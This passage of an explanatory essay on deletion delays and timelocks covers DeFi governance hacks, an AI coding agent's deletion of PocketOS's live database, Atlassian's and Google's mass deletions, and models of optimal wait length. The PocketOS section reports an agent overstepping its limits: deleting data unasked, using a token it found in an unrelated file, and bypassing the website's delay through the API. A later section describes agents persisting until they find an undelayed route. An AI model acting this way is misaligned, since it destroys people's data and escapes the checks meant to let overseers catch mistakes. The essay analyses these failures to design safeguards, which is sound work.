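a × p(W) × L − b × c × W.

Suppose, as an invented example, that every two years a protocol approves one harmful change that would cost $20 million and needs one urgent repair, losing $1 million for each day the repair is delayed. A two-day wait that catches half of the harmful changes saves $5 million a year and costs $1 million, for a net saving of $4 million. A seven-day wait that catches 70% of them saves $7 million a year but costs $3.5 million, for a net saving of $3.5 million. The longer wait would be better if the protocol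 could stop the losses immediately while the repair waited.

Compound had no such switch for its rewards. One contributor later proposed a way for the community to reverse a flawed change. Returning to the old code is probably safer than deploying a new fix, because people have already used the old code. However, a quick reversal could also undo a change that somebody urgently needed.

### Sonne Finance, 2024: a thief who knew when the wait would end

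Sonne Finance ran a copy of Compound's lending software on Optimism, a network connected to Ethereum. On 14 May 2024 a thief took about $20 million from Sonne by exploiting a well-known weakness in newly opened lending markets that had no deposits yet. *Sonne Finance Incident Analysis* (2024), by the smart contract auditor CertiK, traces it to a $7.5 million theft from another protocol in April 2023, and reports that Sonne's team knew of the weakness and had taken precautions.

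Sonne's users had voted unanimously in early May to open a market for a token called VELO. The team scheduled separate transactions behind a two-day timelock, one to create the market and others to set how much people could borrow against deposits in it. Once the delay ended, anyone could run them. The thief did so and took the money before the new market was safe. *Explained* (2024), by Halborn, another security company, attributes the theft to the combination of separate steps and open access, which let the attacker decide when and how each step ran.

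The timelock worked as intended, but its expiry time was public, which gave the thief two days to prepare and an exact moment to begin. Sonne's team could have removed this advantage by putting all the steps into a single transaction, so that nobody could act between them. It could also have limited who could run the steps, as it did on Base, another network. Letting anyone run them prevents a team from holding back a change that voters have approved, but that is a weak reason to allow it for a procedure that is dangerous when half finished.

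The team learned of the attack about 25 minutes after it happened and paused the markets. An outsider had meanwhile saved about $6.5 million by adding roughly $100 worth of VELO to the empty market. A similar deposit when the market opened might have prevented the whole theft.

Yearn, a protocol that invests its users' deposits elsewhere, had put money into Sonne and was supposed to be monitoring its timelock. In *Sonne Timelock*, a Yearn contributor called spalen describes how Yearn checked Sonne in March 2023, persuaded it to lengthen the delay from one day to two, and set up an alert to a group chat whenever anyone scheduled a change. Tenderly, the company that supplied the alerts, later stopped supporting the feature that this one used, and the alert disappeared. Tenderly had announced the end of support to Yearn in a private chat.

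The last alert came on 4 January 2024. Sonne normally used the timelock every two weeks to withdraw its profits, so about nine expected alerts failed to arrive before the theft, and nobody noticed for more than four months. A less important alert, on changes to the length of the delay, was still in place, and a broken alert is hard to tell from one with nothing to report. Yearn had in effect doubled Sonne's waiting period, but without the alerts it could not use that time.

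With the alert in place, Yearn would have had two days to withdraw its money. But it would have seen a routine notice about a market that voters had unanimously approved, so someone would still have had to connect the notice with the known weakness. spalen concludes that an investment strategy includes its monitoring and alerts as well as its code.

### Drift, 2026: no delay when it was needed

Thieves stole users' money from Drift, an exchange on the Solana network, on 1 April 2026. Garcia (2026) put the loss at $280 million in *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million*, and Drift later raised the figure to $295 million. Drift's *Recovery Plan for Affected Users* (2026) cites the security firm Mandiant in attributing the theft to a group linked to North Korea.

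A Security Council of five people controlled Drift's most powerful settings, and any two members could approve a change. The attacker tricked two members into signing transactions that looked routine but would hand over control. Signed transactions on Solana normally expire within minutes, but these used a feature that keeps them valid indefinitely, so the attacker could submit them whenever he chose. On 1 April he took control with two transactions, seconds apart, and then emptied the exchange's accounts with 31 withdrawals in about 12 minutes.

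Five days earlier, on 27 March, Drift had moved its council to a new configuration with no timelock. TRM Labs' *North Korean Hackers Attack Drift Protocol In $285 Million Heist* (2026) says this removed the delay that would have allowed someone to step in, but doesn't say how long the delay was. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) confirms that there was no delay at the time of the theft and says Drift had planned the move because a council member was changing. It doesn't mention an earlier delay, so the claim that Drift had a timelock and removed it rests on TRM Labs.

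The move cancelled the signatures the attacker had already collected. By 30 March he had obtained new ones, which he held for up to two days before using them. Nobody could object during that time because what the members had signed was not on the ledger. A waiting period helps reviewers only if it starts with an announcement they can see. A timelock would have made the handover of control public before it took effect.

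TRM Labs and BlockSec both argue that a timelock would have allowed Drift to find and stop the attack. Both sell services to companies in this position, but their argument is convincing here. Compound's reviewers had to find a subtle error in code that did roughly what they wanted, whereas any council member at Drift could have seen at a glance that a stranger was about to become its administrator. The attack would probably have failed if Drift had a 48-hour timelock and an alert, but without the alert it might well have succeeded two days later.

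Drift has made timelocks on sensitive operations a condition of reopening, together with alerts and real-time monitoring. Its recovery plan also reports that after the theft, Wormhole, a service that moves assets between networks, held two of the thief's transfers until late July. One contained tokens representing about 59 bitcoins, and the other contained tokens representing about 558 ether. At the price implied by Drift's figures, the ether was worth about $1.25 million. That was a small part of the total, as about $293 million had already reached four wallets on Ethereum, but the delay gave investigators nearly four months to try to recover it.

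## Ways an action escapes the delay

Drift had no timelock when it was attacked. More often, a company has a delay, but the harmful action takes a route the delay doesn't cover. A delay protects something only if it covers every way that thing could be lost. For example, a time lock on a vault door doesn't stop a gang that breaks in through the wall.

The inequality D + R < W treats the waiting period as a single number. If there are n routes to the same loss, with waits W₁ to Wₙ, the number that matters is the shortest one open to whoever is making the request:

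W = min(W₁, W₂, …, Wₙ).

Suppose the retailer's agent could destroy the customer database by shutting down the project that contains it, which has a 30-day wait, or by sending a direct command, which has no wait. Then W is zero, and would stay zero even if the provider lengthened the project's wait to 90 days. The retailer can close the gap by finding a way to delay the direct command or by taking away the agent's permission to send it.

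It is easy to overlook that deleting a container can bypass the delay on its contents. Google's file storage can keep deleted files recoverable for a set time, but someone who deletes the whole project can still destroy them. Google Cloud therefore advises customers to place a lien on the project or keep copies of important files in a different one. Anyone who can change the length of a delay to zero can also escape it and act at once. Drift's timelock was removed this way, if TRM Labs is right.

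| Gap in the delay | How the retailer could lose its database |
|---|---|
| A second interface without the delay | The provider's website holds deleted databases for two days, but a command from a program deletes them at once |
| A permanent-delete option | A script that normally marks old data for deletion runs in the mode that erases it |
| A wait that the requester chooses | The agent asks for 7 days where a colleague would have left it at 30 |
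| Backups that go with the original | One deletion removes the database and its nightly copies |
| An emergency override | The agent's login can also purge what it has just deleted |

### PocketOS, April 2026

On the afternoon of Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. Jer Crane, the founder, posted a long account on X the next day, and Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, published its own soon afterwards.

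Some reports give the date as 25 April. AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reproduces one dating it to "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday. Tom's Hardware (2026) shows Crane's post, dated 25 April, which places the incident "Yesterday afternoon".

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, it was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found a mismatch in the login details. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, Railway's name for a virtual disk. For that it needed a token, a password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses.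 The agent used it to send one request to Railway's API, the interface for programs, which deleted the volume with the live database in what Crane says was nine seconds.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive on X within ten minutes. Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, and the newest copy Crane could find elsewhere was three months old. On Saturday morning, drivers came to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored the old copy and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports Crane's message on Monday 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full.

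In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, Abdelwahab confirms that a user who deleted a volume on the company's website had 48 hours to undo it, while the same deletion through the API was immediate and final. Anyone holding a token that could delete the volume could therefore avoid the wait by using the API.

Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be restricted and that each is in effect a master key. Abdelwahab disagrees, listing tokens limited to a single workspace or project, and says that PocketOS's token had the widest access possible. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest option gave too much access. A token limited to the staging environment would have stopped the agent. But the narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes limit where the holder can act rather than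 what the holder can do, so Crane still seems right that Railway offered no token that could only manage web addresses.

Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the backups. Crane believed the deletion had destroyed them, and Railway's documentation supported that belief. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion spread to the backups and made them look unavailable on the website, which leaves it unclear whether they still existed. Railway also keeps off-site "disaster backups" for every customer in case a data centre fails. The recovered data presumably came from these, though Abdelwahab doesn't quite say so.

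When Crane asked the agent for its reasons, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. It also listed the rules it said it had broken. Crane calls the reply a confession, but it is weaker evidence than that, because a language model writes such an explanation after the event and it may not match what caused the action. One of the listed rules prohibited destructive commands that the user hasn't requested, but it was about git, a tool for tracking changes to code, and didn't strictly cover deleting a disk. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

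A delay on the API would very probably have saved the database. Crane was contacting Railway ten minutes after the deletion, so a one-hour wait would have been enough, as long as the deletion request took the database offline at once and so revealed the mistake. PocketOS could also have protected itself by keeping a recent backup with another company.

### The gap Railway knew about, and one that remained

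Eleven days earlier, another Railway customer had lost a live database through the same gap. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes how the customer found two volumes attached at the same place, tried to delete the spare one through the API, and deleted the one with the data instead. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made on the website, for which Railway emails the user a link to restore the volume. The employee wrote that the API "bypasses this safeguard". Railway's API documentation did state that the deletion was permanent.

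So Railway had documented the difference between the two routes before the PocketOS deletion. Abdelwahab calls the agent's request a "legacy" one, but in mid-April Railway was still telling customers that its API worked this way. The warning in the documentation could help only a person or agent who read it before sending the request.

The employee's reply didn't mention the disaster backups, although antjanlaban had asked whether Railway had any copy at all. The thread closed automatically for inactivity. It isn't clear whether the off-site copies could have helped, but a customer whose loss attracts no attention shouldn't count on a rescue like the one PocketOS got.

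After the PocketOS deletion, Railway applied the website's 48-hour wait to deletions through the API and began delaying the deletion of backups too. Abdelwahab writes that all deletes now work this way. In the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a reply to sungkhum confirms that volume deletions through the API now have a two-day grace period.

A user can also lose data on Railway without deleting a volume. *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026) reports that a customer accidentally replaced a database volume on 7 May, and asks whether anything could be done. The answer was that a deleted volume would have a 48-hour grace period, but that if the customer had wiped the volume instead, there was "no path forward". Railway's documentation for its Postgres databases still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and recommends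 exporting the data separately.

Wiping and deleting are separate commands, but the owner loses the data either way. Railway had delayed only the one that made the news. It is more careful elsewhere. If a customer uses the website to switch off the archive used to restore a database to an earlier point, Railway prepares the deletion but doesn't carry it out until someone has reviewed it and clicked "Deploy". Companies tend to add such protections one command at a time, often after an accident, so some commands are likely to be missed unless someone reviews them all together.

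### Atlassian's permanent mode

People made the same sort of mistake before agents did. In April 2022 a script at Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira, deleted the sites of 775 customers. A site holds everything a customer keeps with Atlassian, including documents, user accounts and permissions.

Atlassian had built the functions of a separate app into Jira and wanted to remove the old app from customers' sites. One team asked another to do this with an existing script, but supplied the sites' ID numbers instead of the apps'. The script called an API that accepted either kind of ID and deleted whatever it referred to. Several checks failed to catch the error (Atlassian, 2022). Reviewers checked which request the script would send but not the list of IDs. A test in the staging environment didn't reveal the error because those IDs didn't exist there. A first live run, on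 30 sites, went well because the team had collected those 30 IDs before the misunderstanding.

The wrong list needn't have caused a disaster, because the script had a recoverable mode, but someone ran it in the permanent one. According to a company explanation quoted by TechRadar (2022), the script could either mark items for deletion, for everyday use, or delete them permanently, for when compliance rules required it.

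Atlassian's script started at 07:38 UTC on 5 April and deleted 883 sites in 23 minutes. Monitoring raised no alarm because the deletions went through a standard workflow. The first customer complained at 07:46, by which time roughly a third of the sites were gone, assuming the script ran at a steady pace. Staff connected the complaint with the script at 08:53. If the script had only taken the sites offline and marked them for deletion, a two-hour wait would have given staff time to save them all.

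Atlassian had backups, and it reports that no customer permanently lost more than five minutes of data. But it restored the first customers only on 8 April and the last on 18 April. Its first method created a new site, with new ID numbers, for each deleted one. Records throughout Atlassian's systems and in other companies' apps still contained the old numbers, so staff had to find and change them. The process had about 70 steps and took about 48 hours for each batch of sites. On 9 April engineers proposed reviving the deleted records under their old numbers instead, which removed more than half the steps and cut the time to about 12 hours a site.

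A waiting period is worth having even where the backups are sound. An object in a pending state keeps its ID, permissions and connections to other systems, so cancelling the deletion can be quick. A backup usually holds only the data, and staff have to rebuild the connections.

The script also deleted the site administrators' contact details, so Atlassian couldn't reach many of its customers. Most of them couldn't use the support form either, because it required the address of a working site. A veto delay depends on affected people being able to object, so if a deletion can also cut off their means of objecting, the wait may run out before they find another way to do so.

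Atlassian immediately blocked bulk site deletions and promised to delete customer data only after a soft delete. By August 2022, it had restricted site deletion to the internal systems that needed it, such as customer support. In November, it described a planned control that would suspend a site for 14 days before deleting it, show its administrators a notice, and let them ask for it back. By then it had also changed the support form so that customers whose sites were missing could use it.

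### UniSuper and the blank field

A requester who can choose the length of the wait may choose one that is too short, as when an agent schedules an AWS key for deletion in 7 days instead of 30. The result can be worse when nobody chooses and the software applies a default. AWS safely defaults to its longest wait. An unsafe default affected UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members.

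In early 2023, Google's staff used an internal tool to set up a private cloud for UniSuper, a group of servers reserved for one customer, and left one field blank. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) explains that the tool then gave the private cloud a fixed term of one year, with automatic deletion at the end. Nobody at Google knew that a blank field did this. When the term ended, Google's systems deleted the private cloud and the hundreds of virtual machines in it.

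The delay in this case was long, but UniSuper got no warning. Google notifies customers before a deletion they have requested, and UniSuper had not requested one. The retailer's colleagues could watch every deletion request for a year and still miss a deletion like this, because it involves no request. They would also have to search for anything with an expiry date.

Google had retired the tool in late 2023, but the term it had already set still applied. After the outage, Google checked every other customer's private cloud for the same problem and changed the behaviour that had scheduled the deletion.

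According to TechSpot, the outage began on 2 May 2024 and service was fully restored on 15 May. UniSuper had kept duplicates of its systems in two places, and the deletion removed both. UniSuper (2024), in a statement with Google, called these places two "geographies", but Google later wrote that the private cloud was in two zones of a single region. The distance between the copies made no difference because both belonged to the same expired subscription.

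Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter in its handbook on running reliable services, warns that automatic duplication, which protects against a fire at one site, also copies a mistaken deletion to every site, probably before anyone can isolate the problem. UniSuper recovered because it also had backups outside the private cloud that was deleted. Some were with another provider, according to its statement, and Google adds that others survived in Google's file storage. PocketOS's backups, by contrast, were inside the volume they were meant to protect.

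### Reasons to keep a way around

Companies sometimes have good reasons to delete data quickly, and a delay without exceptions can also do harm. The simplest design would still be to close every gap and let nobody skip the wait, as CVS Health does with its pharmacy safes.

Privacy law is the usual reason for a permanent-delete option. If a shopper asks the retailer to erase her records, keeping them recoverable indefinitely would defeat the request. Google's handbook says a service must destroy data within a reasonable time after a user deletes it.

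A reasonable time seldom means immediately, though. The EU's data protection law requires erasure "without undue delay" and normally gives a company one month to tell the person what it has done, so a 14-day wait fits. If deleted data waits 14 days and then stays in backups for another 30, however, the last copy goes after 44 days, and the company may need to shorten one of the two periods. A company can usually satisfy the law with a delay of sensible length and doesn't need a mode that skips it.

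If a system must offer permanent deletion, it should be hard to use by accident. Google's API design guidance describes a separate request for permanently removing a soft-deleted item, and the request must include the item's name. A company can then grant permission for that request to fewer people. Atlassian had put the permanent option in the same script as the everyday one, so an employee running an ordinary clean-up could reach it by choosing the wrong mode.

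Cost is a more ordinary reason to exempt an action from the delay. A company pays to store deleted data during the wait, and the extra storage equals the amount deleted each day multiplied by the length of the wait. If the retailer's programs create and delete 1,000 gigabytes of temporary files a day, a 30-day wait means storing an extra 30,000 gigabytes. At a round price of $0.02 per gigabyte per month, that is $600 a month. A 7-day wait would cost $140. Google Cloud says soft delete is unlikely to be worth having for some data, and that the bill depends mostly on how fast the customer deletes. The retailer can sensibly exempt the temporary files, but it should name the one location where they are stored in advance, because an agent that can choose which deletions to exempt can bypass the wait.

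Emergencies are the strongest case for skipping the delay. Compound's reward tokens kept leaking for days while the repair went through the usual process. But the urgent step is usually to stop something, which can be undone. If the retailer finds customers' card numbers in a public folder, it has to block access within minutes but can delete the folder a week later. An emergency power that can only pause, block or disconnect is enough for most crises, and an agent that uses it wrongly causes an outage rather than a permanent loss.

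In a few cases, data must be destroyed immediately, and someone other than the requester should have the power to skip the wait. As with Joseph Hall's override and Azure's purge permission, a bypass is dangerous if the person or agent the wait is meant to stop can use it. If a security officer has permission to purge deleted data and the agent doesn't, an agent that deletes data by mistake can't skip the waiting period.

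Two of the cases above show how this arrangement can fail. At PocketOS, the agent wasn't supposed to have a token that could delete live data, but it could read a file that contained one. An override is separate only if the agent can't reach its credentials, for instance because they are on a physical device in the officer's desk. At Atlassian, two teams and a reviewer took part, but none of them saw what was about to happen because they were looking at commands and ID numbers. Almost anyone would have stopped at a request to delete 883 customers' entire sites, so the person with the override should see the names and number of the things to be deleted.

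### Agents and the undelayed route

Railway put the delay on its website because its designers expected people to delete things by mistake there. Programs used the API, and a program that an engineer had written and tested was less likely than a person to delete the wrong disk. This reasoning doesn't hold for AI agents, which usually work through commands and APIs, as programs do, but choose their actions as they go.

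A small calculation shows how much this matters. Write p for the share of mistaken deletions that take a route without a delay, and m for the share of delayed ones that nobody catches in time. The share that ends in permanent loss is

p + (1 − p) × m.

Suppose, as an invented example, that staff making mistakes use the API 5% of the time, agents use it 90% of the time, and people miss one delayed deletion in ten.

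| | Staff | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Delay on the website only | 14.5% | 91% |
| Website delay made so long that people catch everything there | 5% | 90% |
| Original delay extended to the API | 10% | 10% |

Lengthening the delay on the website helps employees a good deal but barely helps agents. Extending the original delay to the API cuts the agents' losses by almost 90%. A company therefore can't assume that a delay shown to work for its employees will also work for agents.

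Persistence makes an agent more likely to find a way around the delay. A person who gets an error message may give up or ask a colleague. Abdelwahab writes that agents make more attempts than people and tend to keep going after a mistake. This is a host's impression, not a measurement, but it fits what happened at PocketOS. If one of ten ways to delete a database has no delay, a person who tries one at random has a 10% chance of finding it, while an agent that keeps trying different ways until the database is gone will always find it.

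A delay can give the agent a reason to look for a way around it. Suppose the retailer's agent deletes a test database to create a new one with the same name, but the provider reserves the name for 30 days. The agent can't create the new database, looks up the error, and reads in the documentation that purging the old database frees the name. If the agent has permission to purge, it will probably do so, and it may later do the same with the live database. The provider could avoid this by releasing the name immediately while keeping the data.

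Nothing in either account suggests that PocketOS's agent was trying to avoid a delay, or that it knew the website had one. It used the API because that was how it worked. But when it lacked a token, it went looking for one. To find the shortest wait in the formula, a company therefore has to count every login the agent can find, as well as the one it starts with. That includes a token somebody saved in a file three years ago to change a web address.

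## Whether anyone notices before the time runs out

Suppose the retailer has put a 30-day wait on every way of deleting its customer database, including through the API. The agent's mistaken deletion still becomes permanent unless somebody cancels it within 30 days. The chance that somebody will depends on how quickly people notice such mistakes, which a company can roughly estimate in advance.

### The chance of a catch

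Some mistakes give no sign that anyone would ever notice. Write q for their share of all mistakes. Among the rest, people spot some within the hour and others after months. Write F(W) for the share of these that someone recognises and cancels within a waiting period of W days. In terms of the earlier inequality, F(W) is the probability that D + R < W. The chance that the wait saves the data is then

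(1 − q) × F(W).

Mistakes that nobody notices can still do harm. If an agent deletes the record of a ten-year guarantee, a customer whose boiler fails in the eighth year may believe the retailer when it tells her she never had one.

The simplest assumption about F is that a mistake nobody has noticed yet is as likely to come to light tomorrow as it was on the first day. Detection times then follow what statisticians call an exponential distribution. If detection and cancellation take five days on average, the chance on any one day is about 18%, and

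F(W) = 1 − e^(−W/5).

| Waiting period | Caught if people would notice every mistake eventually | Caught if nobody would ever notice 20% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 33% | 26% |
| 7 days | 75% | 60% |
| 30 days | 99.8% | 80% |
| 90 days | almost 100% | 80% |

Extending the wait from 2 days to 7 more than doubles the number of mistakes caught. Extending it from 30 days to 90 adds almost nothing, and in the last column one mistake in five gets through however long the wait is. At that point the retailer can catch more only by making silent mistakes visible, for instance by taking the database offline as soon as the agent asks to delete it.

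F depends only on the ratio of the wait to the average detection time, so halving the detection time has the same effect as doubling the wait. If detection takes five days on average, a 14-day wait catches 94% of noticeable mistakes. A 7-day wait catches the same share if the average falls to two and a half days. An alert that reaches the right person, such as an alarm on attempts to use a key pending deletion, may therefore be a less burdensome improvement than a longer wait.

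### Quarterly keys and quiet weekends

The exponential assumption suits a database that many people use every day, but not an encryption key that a single accounting program uses once a quarter.

Suppose an agent schedules that key for deletion on a random day, and somebody cancels the deletion as soon as the program fails. The next use is equally likely to fall on any of the following 91 days. With a 7-day wait, the chance of catching the mistake is 7/91, or 8%. With a 30-day wait, it is 30/91, or 33%. If staff need two days to trace the failure and cancel, the chances drop to 5% and 31%, and only a wait of at least 93 days would catch every such mistake.

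If the retailer had relied on the average alone, it would have overestimated the chance of a use during the waiting period. The mean time until the next use is about 45 days, and an exponential distribution with that mean would give 14% for a 7-day wait and 48% for a 30-day one. These figures are too high because the program runs on a fixed timetable, so its next run is no more likely to fall in the first week than in the tenth.

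Most companies have some things they use daily and others they use rarely. If 80% of the retailer's mistakes concern things in daily use, which take five days on average to notice, and 20% concern things used quarterly, the retailer would notice 62% of its mistakes within 7 days and 86% within 30. Nearly all the mistakes still unnoticed after 30 days concern things used quarterly, so the retailer would do better to lengthen the wait for those than for everything.

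Very short waits can also pass entirely outside working hours. Suppose the retailer's staff work from nine to five, Monday to Friday. A 48-hour wait, the length Railway uses, contains no working time if it starts between five on Friday afternoon and nine on Saturday morning. That window is 16 of the week's 168 hours, so an agent that sends requests at a steady rate around the clock will send nearly one in ten when nobody is due at work before the deadline. Any wait longer than 64 hours, the time from Friday evening to Monday morning, includes some working time unless there is a public holiday.

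### More deletions than anyone can read

So far the formula has covered only mistakes that are caught when somebody notices that something is gone. The retailer could instead have an employee check the pending deletions for mistakes, which would also catch those that cause no failure.

A waiting period works only while the reviewer can keep up. Suppose agents schedule 200 deletions a day and she can review 50. The other 150 go through unseen. Lengthening the wait from 7 days to 30 raises the number of pending deletions from 1,400 to 6,000, but she still reviews 50 a day while 200 arrive. If requests arrive at a steady rate of r a day and she can review c a day, the share she reviews cannot exceed c/r, however long the wait is.

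She could try to review all 200 faster. An eight-hour day allows nearly ten minutes each for 50 reviews, but less than two and a half minutes each for 200. That may be enough time to recognise a folder of temporary files, but not to find out whether an old database still has users.

A longer wait helps when deletions come in bursts. If an agent schedules 200 deletions on Monday and none for the rest of the week, a reviewer who can read 50 a day needs four days to check them. With a 2-day wait she would see half of them, and with a 7-day wait she would see them all. The wait has to be long enough for her to work through the largest bursts, and she still has to read deletions at least as fast as they arrive on average.

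The order in which an employee reads the requests also matters. If she starts with the oldest and can't keep up, she will soon be reading only requests whose waiting periods are about to end, with no time left to ask anyone about them. If she reads 50 of every 200 requests at random, she sees about a quarter of the mistakes. If software can rank the requests so that the top 50 contain 80% of the mistakes, she sees 80%. A ranking that depends on the agent's own description of what it is deleting could fail badly, because an agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy will describe it as a test copy.

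Review and ordinary noticing add to each other. Take the 7-day wait that catches 60% of mistakes when nobody would ever notice a fifth of them. If the employee also reads a random quarter of all requests and recognises every mistake she reads, the combined figure is

1 − (1 − 0.25) × (1 − 0.60) = 70%.

With a 30-day wait it is 85%. No wait could have reached that without her, because she also finds a quarter of the silent mistakes.

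### The best length when waiting costs money

As with Compound's governance timelock, a longer wait costs more, and the retailer pays for it on every deletion, including the correct ones.

Write s for the share of deletions that are mistakes, L for the loss from a mistake that nobody cancels, k for the cost of keeping one item pending for a day, and T for the average detection time. The expected cost of each requested deletion is

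s × L × [1 − (1 − q)(1 − e^(−W/T))] + k × W.

An extra day is worth having as long as the loss it is expected to prevent exceeds k. Setting the two equal gives the best length:

W* = T × ln[ s × L × (1 − q) / (k × T) ].

In an invented example, one deletion in a hundred is a mistake, each mistake loses $50,000, and each day of waiting costs $2. Mistakes take five days to notice on average, and 20% are never noticed. The expected loss from noticeable mistakes is then $400 per deletion, and five days of waiting costs $10. The ratio is 40, and its natural logarithm is about 3.7. Multiplying that by the five-day detection time gives a best wait of about 18 days.

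| Waiting period | Expected cost per requested deletion |
|---|---|
| None | $500 |
| 7 days | $213 |
| 18 days | $147 |
| 30 days | $161 |
| 60 days | $220 |

Waiting 12 days longer than the best period costs an extra $14, and waiting 11 days less costs an extra $66. The retailer won't know the average detection time exactly, so erring towards a longer wait is sensible.

Because of the logarithm, the best wait depends only weakly on the size of the loss. If a mistake cost $500,000 instead of $50,000, the best wait would rise only from 18 days to 30. Doubling the average detection time to ten days has the same effect. If the data is worth only $100, the quantity in brackets is less than one, so its logarithm is negative and the best wait is zero. This matches the earlier advice to exempt temporary files.

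With the same figures, each extra day of waiting before deleting the quarterly key prevents an expected loss of $400/91, or about $4.40, and costs $2. These amounts are the same for every day of the quarter, so the retailer should wait the full 91 days. If a day cost $5, it should not wait at all. AWS allows a waiting period of at most 30 days, which is another reason to follow its advice and disable such a key for a few months before scheduling its deletion.

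### How soon people report lost data

These sums depend on detection times that most companies have never measured, but Google describes its own experience in its reliability handbook.

It lists 15, 30, 45 and 60 days as common soft-delete periods, and says that most account hijackings and data problems are "reported or detected within 60 days". It concludes that the case for keeping deleted data longer than that may not be strong.

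"Most" could mean 51% or 99%, and the difference matters a great deal to anyone choosing a shorter wait. If detection times are exponential, the share found within 30 days follows from the share found within 60:

F(30) = 1 − √(1 − F(60)).

| If this share comes to light within 60 days | Within 7 days | Within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8% | 29% |
| 90% | 24% | 68% |
| 99% | 42% | 90% |

Google's conclusion holds in the bottom row. In the top row, doubling the wait from 60 days to 120 would catch another quarter of the problems, which could easily justify the extra storage. The figure mixes lost data with hijacked accounts, and owners may notice a hijacking sooner because they can't log in. It also covers only problems that somebody eventually found, so it contains no information about q.

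The same chapter mentions a study of 19 data recovery efforts at Google. The most common user-visible losses came from software bugs that deleted data or broke the links between records. The hardest cases were small, steady losses discovered weeks or months after the faulty software was released. Google expects users to notice quickly if an entire database empties at once, but a gradual loss might take days to attract the right person's attention.

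Google Music, which stored people's songs, had a loss of this kind in 2012. On 6 February Google first ran a new version of the program that removed songs after users had deleted them. A timing fault between the program's stages made it remove other songs as well, but nothing seemed wrong at the time. On 6 March, 29 days later, a user reported that the player was skipping tracks that used to work, and staff at first treated this as a possible streaming fault. The next day an engineer traced it to the deletion program. On 8 March a check of the whole collection found that about 600,000 songs belonging to 21,000 users had lost their audio.

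If the program had hidden the songs for 30 days before deleting them, the wait would have ended for the first ones on 7 March. The engineer found the cause that day, but nobody knew which songs to save until the next. A 60-day wait would have left about a month to save them. Without a wait, Google had to fetch more than 5,000 backup tapes by truck. About 161,000 of the songs had disappeared before they were backed up to tape, though Google could reinstate most of those from copies in its own store.

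With 21,000 people affected, somebody had probably come across a skipped track before 6 March. But a skipped track looks like a bad connection, and few people would guess that their music had been deleted, so users can notice a problem long before they realise they have lost something.

Google has since used software to shorten that time. Gmail runs daily checks that compare its records with one another, and its developers rely on them to find inconsistencies within 24 hours. For deletions, Google recommends an alarm on the total rate, set at an extreme level such as ten times the 95th percentile (the rate that the service exceeds only 5% of the time). If the retailer deletes fewer than 40 customer records on 95% of days, the alarm would sound at 400. It would catch an agent that was deleting thousands of customer records, but not one that deleted the whole database with one request, which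 counts as a single deletion unless the retailer also counts the records inside.

### Domain names that their owners took back

The closest thing to a public count of cancelled deletions comes from internet domain names. A company rents a .com name through a registrar, and Verisign, the registry, keeps the master list. If the company doesn't renew, the registrar eventually deletes the name and someone else can take it.

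Michael Speicher of High Voltage Interactive lost his company's domain name in February 2002. The registrar had sent the renewal notices to an email address he no longer used. When no payment came, it deleted the name, which anyone could then register immediately. A broker of web traffic registered it and pointed it at a page of sponsored links. The company's email and website stopped working, but by then the name had a new owner. A US government agency had earlier lost a domain name after its contact addresses failed in a similar way, and got it back only because the registrars cooperated.

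ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, had proposed a remedy three days before Speicher's loss. ICANN's *Redemption Grace Periods for Deleted Names* (2002) describes a 30-day "safety net" after any deletion, during which the owner could recover the name. The registry would disconnect the name throughout, which ICANN expected to draw attention to the coming loss. The website would therefore stop working 30 days before the name was lost instead of afterwards.

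Of the 47 comments ICANN received, 28 supported the idea and 7 opposed it. Most opponents wanted ICANN first to make registrars delete expired names by a fixed deadline, and some objected to the recovery fee. Many supporters thought 30 days was too short and suggested 45, 60 or 90. ICANN gave no figures on how long owners took to notice, so no one could show which period was right.

New names did not get the same protection. Registrars could delete a name within five days of registering it and get a full refund, and ICANN's technical group feared that speculators would register millions of names, delete them all, and hold a free 35-day option on each. The group also thought that a name its owner had hardly begun to use needed less protection. ICANN's *Expired Registration Recovery Policy*, the current rule, keeps the exemption for new names, the 30-day period and the disconnection.

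Domain registries record how often people restore deleted names. Verisign's *Registry Operator's Monthly Report* (2013) counts about 2.7 million deletions of .com names in June 2013 and 113,079 restorations, or about one restoration for every 24 deletions.

Nearly 3,800 owners a day used the waiting period that month. The 4.2% is roughly the share of deletions that were mistakes multiplied by the share of those mistakes that owners caught, and Verisign reports neither separately. If 5% of the deletions were mistakes, owners caught 84% of them, but if 20% were mistakes, they caught only 21%.

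The 4.2% is imprecise. The 2.7 million deletions presumably include new names that registrars dropped within five days, which nobody could restore. If there were a million of these, owners would have restored 6.7% of the eligible names. Some owners may also have let a name go on purpose and then changed their minds, so their restorations would not be corrections of mistakes. Verisign's *Registry Operator's Monthly Report* (2026) defines separate counts for names dropped in the first few days and for later deletions, so an analyst with each registrar's counts could exclude the names that were never restorable.

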